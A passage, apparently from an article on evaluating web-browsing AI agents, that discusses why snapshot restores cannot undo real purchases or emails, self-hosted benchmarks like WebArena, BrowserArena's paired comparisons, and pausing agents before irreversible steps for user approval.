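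The snapshot doesn't include anything outside the machine. If an agent buys a train ticket and the researcher then restores the snapshot, the screen shows an unpaid basket again, but the railway still has the order and the money. A sent email stays in the recipient's inbox.

Researchers can avoid this by running the websites themselves. WebArena, a widely used test, has 812 tasks on six self-hosted sites with fixed initial states (*Surfer 2*, 2025). The sites include an online shop and a copy of the code-hosting site GitLab. *Beyond Browsing* (2024) explains that when a task changes a site, the test checks the new state, for instance whether the right items are in the basket. Purchases on these sites are harmless and repeatable. But a self-hosted shop leaves out some of what makes live sites difficult, such as sellers who reply to questions and other customers who take the last item.

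*BrowserArena* (2025) compares two randomly chosen language models head-to-head on a task of the user's choice. It is built on the code of Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing chatbots. Each model controls its own browser and receives the user's request, the pages it has open and a list of the elements it can click. BrowserArena then displays the results. The design resembles RoboArena's paired robot tests.

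Two agents in separate browsers still act on the same live website. If the task is to find the cheapest train, their attempts are close to a matched pair, although prices may change between them. If the task is to buy a ticket, two successful agents will buy two tickets, and if only one seat is left, the faster agent will make the other's task impossible.

For such tasks, a team could have both agents stop just before the step that can't be undone. The user would compare two filled shopping baskets or two draft emails and approve only one. The user could then compare most of the work fairly, but not its consequences, since a colleague, for example, can reply only to the email that was sent.
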